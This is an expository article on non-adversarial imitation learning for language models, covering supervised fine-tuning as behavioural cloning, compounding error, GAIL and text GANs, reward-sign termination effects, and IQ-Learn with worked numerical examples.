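# Non-adversarial imitation learning for large language models

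## What does it mean to train a language model by imitation?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then on a much smaller set of example responses. Both stages are forms of imitation learning, in which a model learns to behave like an expert from records of the expert's behaviour, without receiving a score for its own. The simplest method is to train the model to copy the recorded choices one at a time. The alternative is to infer from the records a numerical reward that represents what the expert was trying to achieve, and then train the model to maximise it. With large neural networks, this usually meant training two models against each other (adversarial training), which is hard to keep stable. Non-adversarial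 imitation learning is the group of methods that infer a reward without adversarial training.

### Text generation as a chain of decisions

Given the prompt "Translate into English: Il pleut", a model might produce the response "It is raining" one token at a time. The model picks "It" based on the prompt, "is" based on the prompt plus "It", "raining" based on everything before that, and finally a special end marker. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat this as a token-level decision process in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the old text with that token added. The state and action fully determine the next state, whereas in robotics the same motor command can leave a robot in different places.

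The language model is the policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a prompt with a response that is assumed to be what an expert would write. It records the action the expert chose at each step, but not the expert's probability for each possible action. For example, if a translator wrote "It is raining", the data doesn't show that they would have written "It's raining" four times in ten. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use this point to distinguish imitation learning from knowledge distillation, where the learner receives another network's full distribution over actions.

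A reward r(s,a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s. Demonstrations contain no rewards, but much of the theory relies on finding rewards that would explain them. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

The last piece of vocabulary is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

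ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Suppose the model picks "It" with probability 0.8 and then "is" with probability 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The pair of state "prompt + It" and action "is" can occur only at step 1 (counting from 0), so its occupancy is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.036. Cundy and Ermon (2023) observe in *SequenceMatch* that, for a model that cannot delete tokens, the occupancy measure is just a discounted probability over partial texts. They also rely on an older result that two policies agree if they have the same occupancy measure. A method can therefore recover the expert's behaviour by matching the expert's occupancy measure.

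### Copying token by token

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to train on demonstrations, adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over all demonstrated tokens. This is maximum likelihood estimation. The example above becomes four separate prediction problems, one for each token and one for the end marker. When the model is learning to predict "raining", its input is the demonstrated text "It is", even if the model would have generated something different.

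Imitation learning researchers call the same procedure behavioural cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss is exactly behavioural cloning in the token-level decision process. The objections to behavioural cloning that roboticists developed over decades therefore apply in principle to SFT, as do the defences.

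### Compounding error

The main objection is that training doesn't constrain what the model does after a mistake leads to text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Every state in training comes from the expert, but in use the states come from the model's own earlier choices, so one bad token can cause this problem.

Cundy and Ermon use a chain to illustrate how errors compound. At each step, the model has a probability ε of picking a token that takes it permanently off the demonstrated text. The probability that none of n tokens does this is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, that is about 13%, so a model that is right 99% of the time at each step goes wrong in about 87% of its 200-token responses.

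In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when its own actions determine which states it reaches. For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, this allows 25 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors did not lead to further errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, and proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it, even one that can query the expert during training.

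These are worst cases, and they depend on details that matter for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. It finds that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with length, provided that the total reward for a response stays within a fixed range, the set of policies the learner can represent includes the expert's, and this set does not grow more complex with length. A longer demonstration supplies more tokens to learn from, so the error per token, ε in the chain, can fall fast enough to offset the extra steps.

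The optimistic theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues drop this assumption and construct cases in which some available model is close to the expert, yet next-token training selects a different one whose error grows in proportion to length. Changing the loss helps only up to a point, since any objective that adds up losses token by token has the same linear growth in the worst case. An estimator that avoids this growth exists, but it requires a min-max optimisation (minimising one quantity while maximising another), which they judge computationally impractical. Neither paper settles whether the optimistic theorem or the pessimistic one applies to a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations. Finite models trained on text by many different people probably never represent the "expert" exactly, which favours the pessimistic reading,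 though how far off they are also matters.

Studies of actual models find that the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ is too simple, but they disagree on the direction of the error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it is too pessimistic, because only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and errors in the other tokens seldom ruin a text. They base this on other people's findings and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks where every position has to be right, such as replacing each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell more steeply than independent errors would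 predict. Accuracy stayed high for short strings, then collapsed at a length between 7 and 344, depending on the model and task.

One reason for the steeper fall may be that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running sum, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and increasing model size did not fix this. But Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did no worse even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model focus less on continuing its context and more on getting the task right, or that removing the earlier reasoning from the context may weaken the influence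 of past mistakes.

This evidence doesn't isolate SFT as the cause, since many of the tested models had also gone through other kinds of training. The closest thing to direct evidence is an older paper, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022), which links poor generated text to the mismatch between training on the expert's text and generating from the model's own. It also reports that perplexity, the usual measure of predictive accuracy, doesn't capture the accumulation of errors. Whether training on the model's own samples fixes the problem is a separate empirical question.

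### Why infer a reward?

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for both a reward under which that behaviour would be the best choice and a policy that pursues that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from how an expert solves a task to why the expert acts that way.

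Inferring a reward can be useful even when the aim is only to reproduce existing responses. A reward on whole trajectories trains the model to take account of how each token affects what follows, which copying does not. The reward can also score a response that no expert wrote, rank several candidate answers to a new prompt, or be used in a later round of reinforcement learning. Wulfmeier and colleagues stress this last use because developers commonly follow SFT with training on human preferences, which needs a reward anyway. All of these benefits assume that the inferred reward captures something of the expert's purpose and not just the surface features of the demonstrations.

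Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Maximum-entropy IRL deals with this problem by giving the policy a bonus for entropy, or spreading its choices. With this bonus, the best policy under a reward of zero picks tokens uniformly at random, which experts don't do. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a search for a reward that is high for the expert and low for other policies, with an inner search that finds the best policy for each candidate reward.

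### Soft Q, soft V and the softmax policy

The entropy bonus also gives the inner search a neat solution. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with the entropy bonuses counted in. The soft value V(s) is the corresponding total from state s before the choice of action. For text, where the next state follows with certainty, the two satisfy

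Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

and the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

This last formula is the softmax. Suppose only two tokens can follow "It": "is", with a Q of 2, and "was", with a Q of 1. Then V is log(e² + e¹), about 2.31, and the policy picks "is" 73% of the time and "was" 27%. Without the entropy bonus, the policy would always pick "is".

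A language model already computes its probabilities this way. Its final layer produces an unnormalised score, or logit, for each token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. We can therefore read the logits as Q-values and their log-sum-exp as V, as Wulfmeier and colleagues do in practice. IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) builds on this kind of correspondence.

### Measuring the distance to the expert

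Once the inner search is solved, IRL comes down to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from expert to policy averages log(ρ_expert/ρ_policy) over the expert's state-action pairs, so it penalises the policy for omitting what the expert does. If the expert makes some choice 10% of the time, the divergence is large when the policy almost never makes that choice and infinite when it never does. Text that only the model produces adds no term of its own to the average.

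The χ² divergence averages (ρ_policy/ρ_expert − 1)² over the same pairs, so it penalises the policy most for making choices much more often than the expert does. The squared term is 81 for a choice the policy makes ten times as often as the expert, but only 1 for a choice it omits. On the 200-token chain, the χ² formula applied to whole sequences gives the squared probability of leaving the demonstrated text, about 0.75. (Cundy and Ermon write "staying", evidently by mistake.) KL gives about 2, or 0.01 per token, which looks harmless. In this example the χ² and KL values can be calculated from each other, so Cundy and Ermon's complaint that KL hides the problem is about scale.

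The χ² divergence divides by the expert's probability, which is zero for text the expert would never write. Cundy and Ermon therefore compare the model with an equal mixture of the expert's text and the model's own, which keeps the ratio finite and explicitly penalizes the model for departing from the expert. Estimating this divergence requires sampling text from the model.

### Reward models, contests and samples

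Methods that learn from demonstrations may need any combination of three things, which discussions of "adversarial" training often conflate. The first is a separate reward model, meaning a second network that scores text. The second is a training contest, in which the policy and whatever does the scoring train in turns, each against the other's latest version. The third is samples from the model during training. Methods that need these samples are online, while those that use only the fixed demonstrations are offline.

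Training methods combine a separate reward model, samples from the policy, and an adversarial contest in different ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has the first two but no contest, since developers train the reward model on human preferences and then freeze it. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes a weakness of freezing it, which is that the policy's outputs can drift away from the text the reward model was trained on as the policy improves. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) keeps retraining a discriminator, a model that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's output. RARO, a 2025 method, keeps the contest but uses a single model for both writing and judging.

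| Method | Separate reward model | Training contest | Samples from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model | yes | no | yes |
| GAIL | yes (the discriminator) | yes | yes |
| RARO | no | yes | yes |
| IQ-Learn, offline | no | no | no |
| IQ-Learn, online | no | no | yes |

"Non-adversarial" means only that the model is not trained against a discriminator. A non-adversarial method can still be slow, because sampling long responses during training takes time with or without a discriminator.

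## How do adversarial methods imitate, and why are they hard to train on text?

Maximum-entropy IRL, in its classic form, runs one training process inside another. An outer loop adjusts the reward, and an inner loop trains a policy from start to finish on the current version of that reward. Written with rewards, the problem is

max_r { E_expert[r] − max_π ( E_π[r] + H(π) ) }

where E_expert[r] is the expert's expected total reward, E_π[r] is the policy's, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. Each outer step raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the best policy under the current reward does. When the expert and the policy behave alike, nothing remains to adjust. The inner maximum is the expensive part, because it is a complete reinforcement learning run. A hundred outer steps with a thousand policy updates each would take 100,000 updates, and a language model would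 have to generate new text for all of them.

### From nested loops to a contest

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proves that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as directly minimising a distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's. Inferring a reward is therefore unnecessary when the goal is a policy. The distance depends on how the method penalises extreme rewards. With no penalty, the policy has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. But a finite set of demonstrations assigns zero to almost every pair of state and action, so a policy that matched it exactly could never produce text that the demonstrations don't contain.

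Ho and Ermon therefore choose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares the policy and the expert with an equal mixture of both, using KL each time, and adds the results. It stays finite even when the policy and the expert have nothing in common. A discriminator D(s,a) can estimate it by learning to output the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy and not from the expert. The GAIL objective is

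min_π max_D E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. (Many later papers swap the labels, so that a high D means "expert".) The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_policy/(ρ_policy + ρ_expert). If the policy makes some choice three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 there.

In this objective the minimisation over policies is the outer problem, whereas in maximum-entropy IRL the outer problem is the search for a reward. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the condition for swapping the order, that the reward is allowed to be any function of state and action. In practice GAIL alternates between the two optimisations without finishing either. One round on text goes as follows.

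1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator takes one gradient step, which raises D on the generated tokens and lowers it on the demonstrated ones.
3. The updated discriminator scores every generated token, and the token earns a reward of −log D. A token with a D of 0.9 earns about 0.11, and one with a D of 0.1 earns about 2.30.
4. A reinforcement learning step adds up the discounted rewards from each token to the end of the response, and makes the tokens with high totals more likely.

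The next round starts with fresh samples from the updated policy. Some implementations update the discriminator after the policy; the only difference is that the previous round's discriminator scores the samples. Ho and Ermon update the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy estimate can't change the policy too much.

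GAIL adapts its adversarial setup from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator can't tell from real data. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that in an ordinary GAN, gradients flow back through the discriminator and indicate how the generator should change its output, whereas GAIL's policy receives only a number. GAIL therefore needs reinforcement learning to determine which actions were responsible for that number.

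The original experiments covered nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every number of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment, roughly as much as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. For a language model, that interaction consists of generating responses.

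GAIL also leaves no useful reward after training. If the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and every token earns the same reward, 0.69. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) address this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a method called AIRL. Its discriminator includes the policy's own probability for each action, which leaves a separate learned component to serve as the reward. They show that this reward can be used to train new policies after the environment's dynamics change. Text has no direct counterpart to that test because adding a token always works the same way, but a reward that still works on new prompts would be valuable.

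### GANs for text, 2016 to 2020

Language researchers began using adversarial training independently of GAIL. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes two obstacles to applying it to text. Tokens are discrete, so gradients can't easily pass from the discriminator to the generator. The discriminator can assess only complete texts, but the generator needs feedback on individual tokens. SeqGAN treats the generator as a policy and trains it by reinforcement learning. To score an unfinished text, it has the generator complete the text several times and averages the discriminator's scores. If three completions of "It is" score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the token "is" gets a score of 0.5. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a review, calls SeqGAN's results promising and notes follow-up work.

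The standard test in this line of work used a small neural network with random weights as the "expert". Researchers could query that network to measure the probability it assigned to each generated text. SeqGAN scored 8.74, where lower is better, against 9.40 for a model trained by maximum likelihood. Later GANs brought the score down to 6.91.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) shows that this progress was largely an artefact of the test, which measures quality and ignores diversity. Dividing a model's logits by a temperature below 1 makes it favour its most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, the ordinary maximum-likelihood model scored 5.50 (lower is better), beating every GAN. Near zero it scored 4.58, even though it produced the same text over and over.

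For a fairer comparison, Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They built their own GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and ran 300 rounds of hyperparameter search for it on each dataset, six times as many as for the maximum-likelihood model. The maximum-likelihood model still produced better news text at every level of diversity. At a temperature of 0.8, it scored 0.32 on BLEU-5, which measures overlap with real text in sequences of up to five words, and 0.41 on Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much a model's outputs repeat one another. LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, scored 0.27 and 0.51, so its text was worse and more repetitive.

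They also found that the generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. A GAN could therefore look better than its starting point just because its output had become less varied, which lowering the temperature also achieves. The GANs that did best had low learning rates and long maximum-likelihood pretraining, which kept them close to the pretrained model.

Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias (the mismatch between training and generation) matters less than the difficulty of training GANs. Their experiments show that the harm from GAN training outweighed its benefits in these models. They don't measure how much harm exposure bias itself does, and they involve small models that write without a prompt. A year later, *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap between GANs and maximum likelihood. Its GAN did slightly better than maximum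 likelihood on one measure of overall similarity to real text, but its neighbouring words were less consistent with each other.

Pretrained language models changed the picture somewhat. Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the policy, and RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier of similar size, as the discriminator. Their version treats a whole response as one action with one reward, so it drops the token-level scoring described above. It also makes three changes for the sake of stability:

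- The discriminator sees the demonstration and the generated response side by side and estimates which is real, because a discriminator that scores each text alone soon becomes too certain to give useful feedback.
- The policy trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a cheaper way to limit the size of each update.
- Demonstrations make up 30% of the policy's training batches at first and fewer later, with a fixed high reward. Wu and colleagues compare this to mixing in the ordinary likelihood loss.

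Human raters preferred TextGAIL to ordinary fine-tuning 59.6% to 34.6% for writing a sentence that uses three given words, with the rest undecided. They preferred it 60.5% to 23.4% for writing the ending of a short story. They had no significant preference on the two tasks without a prompt. The texts were short, averaging between 11 and 27 words.

The most informative results come from removing parts of the system. The full system had a perplexity of about 15 on the three-word task. Without PPO, training diverged and perplexity rose to 111. Without the mixed-in demonstrations, it reached 133. SeqGAN with only a pretrained model added also diverged, at 140. Replacing the paired discriminator with an ordinary one cut the BLEU-2 score from 16.2 to 13.7, below the 15.7 of plain fine-tuning. So adversarial training helped only when combined with all of these components, one of which was a form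 of supervised fine-tuning.

The discriminator did learn something beyond surface style. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. A discriminator trained from random weights scored 51.2%, so most of that ability came from pretraining. The policy's output was still distinguishable from human writing. A newly trained classifier identified TextGAIL's output with 77% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, though below the 94% for ordinary fine-tuning.

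### GAIL on larger models

Wulfmeier and colleagues study GAIL on larger models in the most detail, using Google's T5 family and PaLM 2. They train a policy, a discriminator, and a value network, all initialized from the language model. The value network predicts future reward, which makes the policy updates less noisy. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and the penalty's weight changes gradually over the first 10,000 steps.

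Even so, GAIL on T5 had to start from a model that had already gone through SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that the model's responses need to resemble the demonstrations from the beginning. If the discriminator can easily identify every response as the model's, it gives them all nearly the same low score, and the policy can't learn which are closer to the demonstrations. Starting from SFT was enough for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On XSUM, where the task is to summarise a news article in one sentence, adding the ordinary likelihood loss to GAIL's loss improved results considerably.

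The researchers describe GAIL as highly challenging to stabilise on PaLM 2 and report no scores for it there. They don't explain what went wrong, so the cause could be the method, the settings, or some property of the model. The result does suggest that a training recipe can work on one family of models and fail on another, even for a team with plenty of computing power.

### The termination problem

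The XSUM runs have a more specific explanation. In most robotics tasks the environment decides when an episode ends, but a language model can end its response at any point by choosing the end marker. It then collects no more reward, which is equivalent to receiving zero. The sign of the other rewards therefore determines whether ending early increases the total reward.

The sign of the reward can teach the policy to write more or less, regardless of how the expert writes. Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish real from generated text, and each token gets a reward of 0.69 as a result. Without discounting, a 25-token summary gets a total reward of about 17 and a 100-token summary gets about 69, so the policy learns to keep writing. If the same discriminator gives −0.69 per token, 25 tokens get about −17 while an immediate end marker gets −0.69, so the policy learns to stop at once.

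When Wulfmeier and colleagues used positive rewards without the likelihood loss, T5-Large often generated text up to the maximum permitted length, and its scores for overlap with the reference summaries fell. The likelihood loss corrects this because the demonstrations show where the end marker belongs. It also keeps the policy's text close enough to the demonstrations for the discriminator to be useful.

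The problem doesn't arise when every episode has the same length, since a constant added to the reward then raises every total equally. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, follow common practice in fixing the episodes of their simulated robots at 1,000 steps. They also show how much depends on the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. A well-trained discriminator yields the log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_expert/ρ_policy), and published methods convert ℓ into quite different rewards:

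| Method | Reward | Expert does it 7.4 times as often (ℓ = 2) | Equally often (ℓ = 0) | Policy does it 7.4 times as often (ℓ = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| GAIL, negative variant | −log(1 + e^−ℓ) | −0.13 | −0.69 | −2.13 |
| AIRL | ℓ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · e^ℓ | −14.8 | 0 | 0.27 |

GAIL's standard reward is positive everywhere, so writing another token always adds to the total reward. The negative variant ranks actions in the same order, but every extra token lowers the total, which favours stopping. AIRL's reward is zero once the policy matches the expert, which removes the bias at the end of training. Before that, its average over the policy's own text is a negated KL divergence, which can't be positive, so the policy has some incentive to stop early. FAIRL, which minimises the KL divergence from expert to policy, rewards actions that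 the policy slightly overuses. Chirra and colleagues cite an argument that this makes the policy spread out and cover the expert's behaviour from the outside in.

### Which faults come from the min-max form?

The termination problem looks like an implementation fault. Ho and Ermon's derivation assumes that episodes never end, in which case positive rewards do no harm. They cause a problem when a program applies them to texts that do end and counts everything after the end as zero. Chirra and colleagues mention a known remedy, which is to add an absorbing state that the process enters when the text ends and never leaves. The discriminator can score this state like any other, so stopping gets a learned reward instead of an arbitrary zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues relied on the likelihood loss and don't report trying an absorbing state with GAIL.

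Other problems come from training the policy against a discriminator. In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) point out that the discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy. Suppose the expert writes "It is" 60% of the time and "It's" 40%, and the policy does the reverse. The discriminator then favours "It is". A policy that fully maximised this reward would write "It is" every time, and the next discriminator would favour "It's". Small updates keep the policy from overshooting, and Arenz and Neumann note that the convergence proofs for adversarial methods hold only for such updates. The limits on update size in GAIL and TextGAIL address this problem, but they make training slower.

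Alternating updates can also fail to converge. In a standard toy example, one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, but players who take small gradient steps in turn circle it indefinitely. Ho and Ermon's theory gives GAIL's game a well-behaved solution when the occupancy measures can vary freely, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on neural network weights will converge.

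Arenz and Neumann avoid the moving target by penalising each new policy for departing from the last one and defining the reward relative to that last policy. With an optimal discriminator, even a large update then brings the policy closer to the expert. They show that AIRL already fits this scheme, so they class it as non-adversarial although it trains a discriminator. They object to the min-max problem, and a discriminator can be used without one. The discriminator still has to estimate a ratio of probabilities. They acknowledge that this is hard in high-dimensional problems, particularly in regions that the policy or the expert seldom visits, and almost all possible texts are in such regions.

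Chirra and colleagues offer some evidence on how much of the instability better engineering could remove. They kept the adversarial training and changed only the reward formula. Starting from the four formulas in the table, they had a language model combine them, as program code, into new candidates. For each candidate they trained a policy to convergence and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. They report that the best formula, found on one simple video game, made training more stable than the human-designed ones did and outperformed them on other games and on simulated robots. They add that non-adversarial methods such as IQ-Learn have had mixed results, and that adversarial methods often do as well or better.

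Those tests don't include language, where the policy chooses each token from tens of thousands and also chooses when to stop. TextGAIL's ablations on text are consistent with those results, since the same adversarial training either diverged or beat fine-tuning depending on the optimiser and the training batches. Even with a better reward formula, GAIL must retrain its discriminator after every policy update and generate new text for each round.

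## How does one Q-function replace the reward model and the discriminator?

GAIL keeps its reward in a discriminator and its policy in a language model, and each goes out of date when the other changes. In maximum-entropy IRL, the soft Q-function determines both the best policy, through the softmax, and the reward, through the equation that links Q, r and V. IQ-Learn (Garg et al.) therefore solves the same kind of problem as GAIL by training only a Q-function and computing the policy and reward from it.

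### From two players to one objective

The derivation starts from the maximum-entropy IRL objective, with a penalty ψ(r) that discourages extreme rewards:

L(π,r) = E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Training chooses the reward to maximise L and the policy to minimise it. The averages in L are taken over the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, so estimating the two middle terms directly requires sampling new text from the current policy.

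We can rewrite the reward in terms of Q. For any policy π, let V^π(s) be the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices in state s. This is the value of continuing with that particular policy, including its entropy bonus. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′)

with an average over s′ if the next state is random. Every Q gives a reward this way. Conversely, for a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q. To see why, suppose two Q-functions gave the same reward and differed by at most d. Their values V^π would also differ by at most d, so the equation would force the Q-functions to differ by at most γd. With γ below 1, that is possible only if d is zero. Searching over Q therefore covers the same ground as searching over rewards.

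The next step removes the policy's samples. At each token the policy collects a reward and an entropy bonus, and averaged over its choices the two add up to V^π(s) − γV^π(s′). Adding these amounts along a text, with discounting, gives a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the one before:

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − γV(s₃)] + … = V(s₀)

Only the value of the initial state remains, so E_π[r] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)], where the factor 1 − γ comes from the definition of the occupancy measure. For a language model, the initial state is the prompt, which the dataset already contains, so computing this term no longer requires generated text.

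Garg and colleagues also restrict the penalty to an average over the expert's state-action pairs. It then combines with the expert's reward into a single term, E_expert[φ(r)], where φ is a concave function (one that curves downwards or is straight). Without a penalty, φ(r) = r. With a squared penalty of strength c, φ(r) = r − cr². The objective is now

J(π,Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′))] − (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)]

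The policy appears only inside V^π, which satisfies

V^π(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ softmax Q(s,·))

The KL divergence is zero when the policy is the softmax of Q and positive otherwise, so the softmax gives the highest value in every state at once. A higher value lowers J, provided φ never decreases, and lowering J is the policy's task. The best policy for a given Q is therefore the softmax, and a formula replaces the inner reinforcement learning run. Substituting it leaves an objective in Q alone:

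J*(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Training maximises J*. Its first term raises the reward for the expert's actions, and its second term prevents the model from raising that reward simply by increasing every logit at the prompt.

### How well behaved is the objective?

J* is concave in Q because log-sum-exp is convex and enters with a minus sign, and a concave, nondecreasing φ preserves the concavity. A concave objective has no local maxima worse than the global maximum where training could get stuck.

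The squared penalty doesn't quite meet the condition on φ, since φ(r) = r − cr² starts to fall once r exceeds 1/(2c). Garg and colleagues show that the best rewards satisfy φ′(r) = ρ_policy/ρ_expert. This ratio can't be negative, so the solution lies where φ is rising. They concede that the objective is less well behaved where φ is falling, and training may pass through that region.

An objective that is concave in Q also may not be concave in the weights of the network that computes Q. For example, if a network computes Q as the product of two weights, w₁w₂, the objective −(Q − 1)² has a single peak at Q = 1. As a function of the weights, it reaches its maximum of 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but falls to −1 at (0, 0), halfway between them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient steps on a language model will find the best Q-function. It does show that a single quantity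 now measures progress, whereas in adversarial training an improvement for one player is a setback for the other.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and the end marker EOS, and the demonstrated response is "A EOS". Let γ be 1, so later rewards count in full. The factor 1 − γ would then make the second term of J* zero. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives the version for γ = 1, which omits this factor. This amounts to summing rewards over a response instead of averaging them over the occupancy measure. The sums stay finite because every response ends, and the value after EOS is zero.

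| State | Logits for A, B, EOS | V | Demonstrated token | Log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2, 1, 0 | 2.408 | A | 2 − 2.408 = −0.408 | 2 − 1.551 = 0.449 |
| Prompt + A | 0, 0, 1 | 1.551 | EOS | 1 − 1.551 = −0.551 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The log-probability is the logit minus the value of the current state, and the implicit reward is the logit minus the value of the next state. Without a penalty, the objective is 0.449 + 1 − 2.408 = −0.959. This equals the log-probability of the whole response, so in this form the objective is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

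Raising the logit for EOS after A from 1 to 2 increases the probability of EOS from 58% to 79% and its reward from 1 to 2. The value of the state after A rises to 2.240, so the reward for A itself falls from 0.449 to −0.240, although the probability of A hasn't changed. This single adjustment updates both the policy and the rewards, whereas GAIL would have needed a policy update, new samples and a discriminator update.

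Using one Q-function removes the discriminator, the inner loop and the alternation between two networks. Anyone with the model's logits can still compute the implicit reward from r = Q − γV(s′). *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) treats this coupling of reward and policy as the common feature of recent non-adversarial IRL methods.

The policy doesn't fully determine the implicit reward. Adding 3 to every logit after A leaves all probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The reward for EOS becomes 4 and the reward for A becomes −2.551, but the total is still 1.449. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that any such shift that depends only on the state doesn't change the first two terms of IQ-Learn's objective, those without the penalty. It concludes that the method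 doesn't identify a unique reward without a further rule that sets the level, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state.

A squared penalty does favour some levels over others, but for reasons unrelated to the expert's purpose. In the example, subtracting 1 from each logit after A and 1.449 from each logit at the prompt makes both demonstrated rewards zero, again without changing any probability. Ending the response immediately then earns −1.449 instead of 0. The demonstrated response earns 1.449 more than ending immediately, both before and after the shift. With γ = 1, the policy fixes the difference in total reward between two complete responses to the same prompt, but the penalty partly determines how the total reward is divided among the tokens.

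### The penalty determines the distance to the expert

Ho and Ermon's penalty gave GAIL the Jensen–Shannon divergence. IQ-Learn allows other choices, and Garg and colleagues single out three:

| Restriction on the reward | Distance between policy and expert |
|---|---|
| Stays between −R and R | 2R × total variation distance |
| Changes by at most K per unit of distance between state-action pairs | K × Wasserstein-1 distance |
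| Pays a penalty of cr² | χ² divergence ÷ 4c |

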